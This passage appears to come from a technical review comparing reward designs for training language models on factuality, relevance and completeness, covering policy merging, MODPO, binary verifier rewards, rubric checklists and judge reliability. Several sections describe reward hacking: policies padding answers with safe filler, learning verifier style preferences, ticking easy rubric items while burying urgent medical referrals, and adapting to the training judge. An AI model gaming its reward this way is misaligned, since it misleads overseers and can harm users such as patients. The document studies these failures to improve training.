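where $V$ predicts the final reward if the answer continues with token $a_t$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the guidance. Training a value model for one quality took about 22 GPU hours. A cheaper alternative uses the log ratio between a PPO-trained network and the starting model, which the first stage already provides. The value models for different qualities can also be merged into one.

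For factuality, relevance and completeness, *Merge and Guide* reports only the merging stage, with the same figures as *Bone Soups*. The guided results come from Llama-2 7B on other tasks:

| Method | Helpful, humorous | Helpful, harmless | Faithful, preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.54 | 6.05 | 2.05 |
| Merging with mixed rewards | 9.46 | 6.87 | 2.56 |
| With separate trained value models | 10.95 | 7.18 | 2.58 |
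| With merged trained value models | 10.09 | 7.04 | 2.50 |
| With merged log ratios | 9.65 | 7.17 | 2.72 |

Guidance helped most with humour, while the merged trained value models made the summaries slightly worse. Every variant also slows generation, because at least one more network has to run at each token. The trained value models learn from a single reward at the end of the answer, so training them on Wu and colleagues' rewards would require adding up the sentence and sub-sentence scores first.

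### Mixing policies instead of rewards

The closed form for the KL penalty shows how mixing policies relates to mixing rewards. Let $\pi_k\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_k/\beta}$ be the optimal policy for reward $k$ alone. If the weights add up to 1, then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\sum_k\mu_kR_k/\beta}=\prod_k\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_k/\beta}\big)^{\mu_k}\ \propto\ \prod_k\pi_k^{\mu_k}.$$

The optimal policy for the weighted sum is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the single-reward policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. A developer could train one policy per reward and combine their probabilities later, without another training run.

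A geometric mean of the two policies gives more probability to answers that are acceptable under both than a coin toss between them would. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the policy for relevance gives answer A 98% of the time, and the policy for completeness gives C 99% of the time. The coin toss gives the balanced answer B only 1.4% of the time, compared with 19% for the geometric mean. This shift also lowers the KL divergence from 0.34 to 0.05.

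Multi-objective decoding (MOD), a 2024 method that *Merge and Guide* uses as a baseline, applies this idea by adding the networks' weighted log probabilities at each token. Rescaling token by token isn't quite the same as rescaling whole answers, so the result is an approximation even if every network is optimal. MOD must also keep all the networks in memory and run them for every token. Its hypervolume was 8.22 for helpfulness and humour, 6.22 for helpfulness and harmlessness and 2.02 for summaries, close to Rewarded Soups on all three.

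### Training on pairs without PPO

Zhou and colleagues keep the weighted sum but replace PPO with an extension of direct preference optimisation called MODPO. It needs pairs of answers in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ on one quality $k$, and reward models for the other qualities. Let $\Delta R_j$ be the score of $y^+$ minus that of $y^-$ on quality $j$, and let $\Delta\ell$ be the same difference in the log ratio between policy and reference model. The closed form then gives

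$$\beta\,\Delta\ell=\sum_jw_j\,\Delta R_j ,$$

because the unknown constant $Z(x)$ cancels. Solving for $\Delta R_k$ and inserting it into the usual loss for pairs gives

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta\,\Delta\ell-\sum_{j\ne k}w_j\,\Delta R_j}{w_k}\Big).$$

Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 73% of the time, so $\Delta R_k=1$, but that answer scores 2 points lower on factuality. With both weights and $\beta$ at 0.5, the combined difference is −0.5 and $\Delta\ell$ should be −1. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's should then be 0.37 times as large under the policy as under the reference model.

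On QA-FEEDBACK, Zhou and colleagues balanced relevance, factuality and completeness, one at a time, against overall preference. They used $\beta=0.5$ and weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on preference. At similar divergence, MODPO's plotted fronts were better than PPO's for all three pairs, most clearly for relevance and factuality. Zhou and colleagues suspect that combining rewards of +1 and −1 with a continuous preference score makes PPO's gradients noisier. The fronts don't show how MODPO would balance relevance against completeness, and the scores again came from the reward models used in training.

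MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours per model, compared with 34.0 for PPO, but each choice of weights still requires its own run. *Merge and Guide* also reports a lower hypervolume for MODPO than for separate PPO runs on helpfulness and humour (6.8 against 8.4), though MODPO's front had three points and PPO's had six.

### What a developer gives up

If the weights are known, one PPO run with those weights trains the network that will be deployed, on its own answers. Merging needs three runs to produce a network for the same weights. Because no training run has scored the merged network's answers or limited its divergence, the developer has to evaluate it at every setting that users can choose. Guided and multi-network decoding require extra computation for every answer.

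MODPO takes less compute to train than PPO but lacks some of PPO's other advantages. It learns from a fixed set of answers, so it can't correct mistakes that appear only as the policy changes. It also compares whole answers, so the relevance and factuality scores no longer show which sentence was at fault.

Merging is more useful when the weights are still uncertain. After three training runs, a developer can evaluate dozens of settings without further training, have people read answers from the most promising ones, and then train the final model with PPO at the chosen weights. The best weights for merging may differ from those for PPO, so the final run may still need adjusting.

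## Does the approach work on larger models with automatic judges?

Wu and colleagues trained a model with fewer than a billion parameters, gave it the passages it needed, and paid people to mark its mistakes. Later experiments use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, often on questions that the model must answer from memory, and other language models mark the mistakes. Accuracy, coverage and relevance still trade off against each other. Which of them gets worse depends mostly on how the reward counts errors.

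### Precision, detail and relevance at 8 billion parameters

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before it answers factual questions. The reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb 1(y\succ y_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $F$ counts the supported claims and $T$ all claims. The three terms are the factual precision defined earlier, the level of detail, and relevance in the paper's sense, which is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's own and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

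The counts come from VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking procedure. A language model splits the answer into claims, a web search finds evidence for each claim, and a language model checks whether the evidence supports it.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts, generating four answers to each. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

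| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

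Training on precision alone more than halved the unsupported claims and increased the supported ones, but the answers became less helpful. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term made the answers more helpful than the untrained model's but slightly reduced precision. The paper's best-known figures come from its main model, which uses only the precision and relevance rewards.

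The formula for precision explains the drift towards safe filler. Adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ raises the expected score when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

A model that scores 0.7 therefore gains from any claim that is more than 70% likely to be true. General statements about immigration law meet that threshold more easily than facts about one lawyer. Under Wu and colleagues' sum, the threshold was 50%. This may be why removing the relevance reward lowered the share of true sentences in their experiment but raised precision here, from 67.1% to 74.5% at $\lambda=0.01$.

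The effect of the small detail term is harder to explain. At 70% precision and $\lambda=0.01$, going from 40 claims to 80 adds 0.007 to the reward through the detail term and slightly more than that through the first term, whereas winning the relevance comparison adds 0.1. Yet with the detail term included, supported claims rose by eight and precision by almost five points. The paper gives one figure per setting, without error margins, so some of this difference may be variation between runs.

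*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the training but shortened it to 400 steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, about a tenth of the published gains, and the level of detail fell. Leaving out the relevance term changed the scores on long answers by less than two points. The run was too short to refute the original result, but it doesn't independently support the claim that precision and detail can rise together.

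### One reward for an answer without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue for a single all-or-nothing reward. An answer gets 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This verifier checks the whole answer at once rather than claim by claim. A statement that the documents neither confirm nor contradict doesn't lower the reward, whereas Wu and colleagues' annotators marked such statements as errors.

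They argue that a policy can earn partial credit from a graded score by making vague statements or true but irrelevant ones, and that a yes-or-no verdict gives it less to exploit. The same reward also works for short questions, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1. After training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

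They compared this reward with one based on VeriScore, using GRPO for both. In the table, the error rate is the share of false claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model.

| Model and reward | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval |
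|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

The VeriScore reward in this comparison measures only factuality, not detail or relevance. With it, the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found a similar drop when it rewarded only precision, and fixed it by adding a relevance term. The comparison is good evidence that one binary reward beats one graded reward, but it doesn't show that a binary reward beats several graded rewards used together.

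A binary reward isn't enough by itself either. When Chen and colleagues made VeriScore binary with a threshold of 0.5, the answers still became less helpful. A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier also failed, because the policy learned which styles the verifier scored higher.

A binary reward of 0 or 1 favours short answers, so the KL penalty has to keep answers from getting shorter. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, so these answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes answers with 5 claims and answers with 30 claims equally often, and each claim is right 90% of the time. Then 59% of the short answers and 4% of the long ones contain no errors. If the penalty is so weak that answers with errors disappear, 93% of the remaining answers are short.

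Training sometimes removed mostly errors and sometimes removed useful content too. On biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong. In a test of different penalties, however, a model wrote brief, uninformative answers at $\beta=0.001$ and kept its content at 0.003. The main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001, so that test presumably used the smaller model. If so, the safe value depends on the model.

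The claim that general abilities survive also needs qualifying. Chen and colleagues stopped training when the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so they used the same benchmarks to choose the model and to judge it. The VeriScore model lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval, which suggests either that its checkpoints were far apart or that the rule didn't apply to it.

### Separate preference models for each principle

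*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) is an earlier test that kept PPO but split the reward much further. Its method, MORLAIF, uses a separate preference model for each of twelve principles, including factuality, relevance, detail and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels by choosing the better of two answers on one principle at a time. PPO then trained five models, from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B, on the combined scores. The baseline used a single preference model.

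People chatted with both versions of the Llama model and made 4,238 judgments comparing their replies. They preferred the version with separate preference models by a large margin. In a second comparison, Williams trained Llama with preference models built on GPT-2-medium, which is about a twentieth of Llama's size. This version did as well as the baseline with a full-sized preference model. GPT-4-Turbo's comparisons of all five models suggest that the advantage of separate preference models shrinks as the language models get larger.

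Williams also tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the geometric mean. On GPT-2-medium, all seven beat the single preference model, and the differences between them were no larger than noise. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and when scores mostly agree on which answer is better, the sum and the minimum usually favor the same answer.

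The benefit therefore seems to come from asking narrower questions. But Williams measured only which reply people or GPT-4-Turbo preferred overall, so these results would not show whether a model had gained on helpfulness but lost on factuality.

### Checklists for long answers

A count of supported claims gives a trivial fact the same weight as a necessary one. Much of the work from 2026 instead uses rubrics, which are checklists written for each question. A language model marks each item as met or not, so the score is close to completeness as Wu and colleagues define it.

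Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared five rewards on the same 4,000 prompts, using GRPO. Two language models wrote a rubric for each question and a third merged them into at most 25 required and optional points. The coverage score $C$ gives up to 0.8 for the required points, and optional points add up to 0.2 once all the required ones are there. Grounding, $G$, is 1 if no sentence lacks support and 0 otherwise. The reward that combines everything is

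$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,R_{\text{rel}},$$

where $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

These results for Qwen3-4B are averaged over two judges and three benchmarks. In a separate creative writing test, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a fixed competitor's.

| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing wins |
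|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25% | 48% | 16 | 21% |
| Grounding only | 55% | 43% | 13 | 11% |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 41% | 55% | 21 | 21% |
| Grounding, rubric | 34% | 63% | 24 | 18% |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 36% | 65% | 27 | 29% |
| Rubric only | 13% | 71% | 38 | 38% |

The averages leave out a fourth benchmark, in which models write biographies from memory. The untrained Qwen model's coverage on it was 44% with one judge and 34% with the other. This looks like a mistake, because no other model in the study, trained or untrained, scored above 11% with either judge. With that benchmark included, training on grounding alone appears to lower coverage by 12.5 points instead of 5.

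The table shows a conflict between factuality and completeness, but the grounding column exaggerates it, because an answer with 38 factual sentences has many more chances to contain an unsupported one than an answer with 13. On the benchmark FACTS Grounding, which supplies the source documents, the untrained model averaged about 9.5 factual sentences per answer, and 44% of its answers were fully grounded. The rubric-only model averaged 28 factual sentences, and 25% of its answers were fully grounded. If errors were independent, about 92% of the untrained model's sentences would be supported, compared with 95% of the rubric-only model's. Training on coverage alone may have made individual sentences slightly more likely to be supported, while making fully grounded answers much rarer.

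Wang and colleagues report the same ordering for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But their summary for that model doesn't match their results by benchmark. They seem to have swapped the figures for the grounding-only reward and the reward that combines grounding with detail and relevance. The summary lists an average grounding of 0.38 for the combined reward, but the benchmark results average 0.45. In both sets of figures, the rubric-only model has the highest coverage and the lowest grounding.

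### When cheap criteria pay for missing ones

Williams found that the way of combining scores made little difference, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a large one. That study trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on checklists of the same kind as those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model are averages over three training runs.

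| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, the policy's coverage score rose and its appropriateness fell by half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. If the two have equal weights, a reminder to drink water gets the same reward as the right decision about urgency, and the reminder is much easier to produce.

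Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the reward. Suppose nine equally weighted criteria form three equal groups. In a weighted sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.11. If a group counts only when all three of its criteria are met, meeting one raises the expected reward by a third of the probability that the other two are met. That is 0.27 if each of the others has a 90% chance of being met and 0.01 if each has a 20% chance, so meeting an easy criterion adds almost nothing when the others in its group are unlikely to be met.

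Every version trained with rubric rewards scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers released with the rubrics scored higher than the untrained model, at 66.3, and matched the best rubric reward on coverage, but it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points. For this task, reinforcement learning on a rubric looks hard to justify when good example answers exist.

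Wang and colleagues' recommendation of a soft sum over strict conditions conflicts with this conclusion less than it seems to. None of their five rewards cancels the credit for coverage when an answer fails on grounding, so their warning about strict conditions rests mainly on the model trained on grounding alone. In the medical study, partial credit within each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion, with an appropriateness of 36.3. Scoring each small criterion separately and adding up the points made the results worse.

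Another remedy is to score what a rubric leaves out. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes that rubric coverage is a form of recall, so training on it produces longer answers with more unnecessary and false content. Its reward adds a precision score, which counts a unit of the answer only if it is both necessary and factually correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, answers from the model trained with this reward beat the untrained model's in 74.1% of comparisons, compared with 22.1% for a model trained on coverage alone. Coverage stayed about the same and the answers became shorter. The method seeks the same balance of relevance, factuality and completeness as Wu and colleagues, but replaces each of their three classifiers with a language model.

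Easy criteria still improve first. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run on 402 instruction-following prompts in which criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria for content and facts remained unmet. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this was measured on the same prompts used to select the checkpoint.

### How far to trust the judges

Two judges can give very different scores to the same answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, the untrained Qwen model wrote biographies with a reference text, and their rubric coverage was 82% according to Gemini 3 Flash and 36% according to GPT-OSS. On the same benchmark, the combined reward raised the share of fully grounded answers by 3 percentage points according to Gemini and by 26 according to GPT-OSS. In the medical study's companion experiment on science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model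 in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%.

A policy can also learn the tendencies of the judge that trains it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades with those of a judge from the same family as the training judge. Before training, the same-family judge gave a pass where DeepSeek gave a fail on about a quarter of the clinicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half.

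Editing answers and rescoring them can reveal such weaknesses before training. In the medical study, mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly removes the evidence that a criterion requires and checks whether the judge still gives credit for that criterion.

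The studies differ in how much separates the evaluation from the reward:

| Study | Scorer in training | Scorer in evaluation | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B | original VeriScore models, GPT-4o | the method of extracting and checking claims |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | comparison with retrieved text |
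| Williams | models trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels | people, GPT-4-Turbo | the source of the prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | language model with a rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS | the judge's instructions and the way of writing rubrics |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | nothing in the clinicians' criteria |

Chen and colleagues' evaluation counts false claims, which is closer to the VeriScore reward than to their own reward, so their result is stronger than a change of judge alone would make it. Wang and colleagues' coverage figures are the least independent, although their creative writing test uses a different judge and no rubric. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* acknowledges that its model may have adapted to VeriScore and that no person checked the answers.

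### What the judges cost

That paper cites an estimate of $4 for a person to check the facts in one long answer. Its training run needed about 16,000 answers, so human checking would have cost $64,000. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, or 22 days for the whole run if it checks one answer at a time. The paper's version processes claims in parallel and takes less than 5 seconds per answer, or 22 hours for the run. The fact-checking models still occupied 32 H100 GPUs, compared with 40 for training the policy and generating its answers. Wu and colleagues' small reward models added very little to the training time.

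The all-or-nothing reward takes less compute because its verifier reads each answer and its documents once. Chen and colleagues also collected the documents for each prompt before training, so the run needed no web searches. They measured two to four times the throughput of VeriScore with the verifier running on eight H100 GPUs.

A judge that marks each rubric criterion separately also needs more requests as the list grows. Wang and colleagues avoid this by asking for all the grounding and coverage labels in one response. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead selects the criteria that best distinguish the current answers. It borrows a statistical model from exam scoring, in which a question that everyone gets right does little to show which student is better. The method reduced the number of requests while remaining competitive with GRPO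 on the full rubric. But it assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, whereas factuality and completeness often move in opposite directions.
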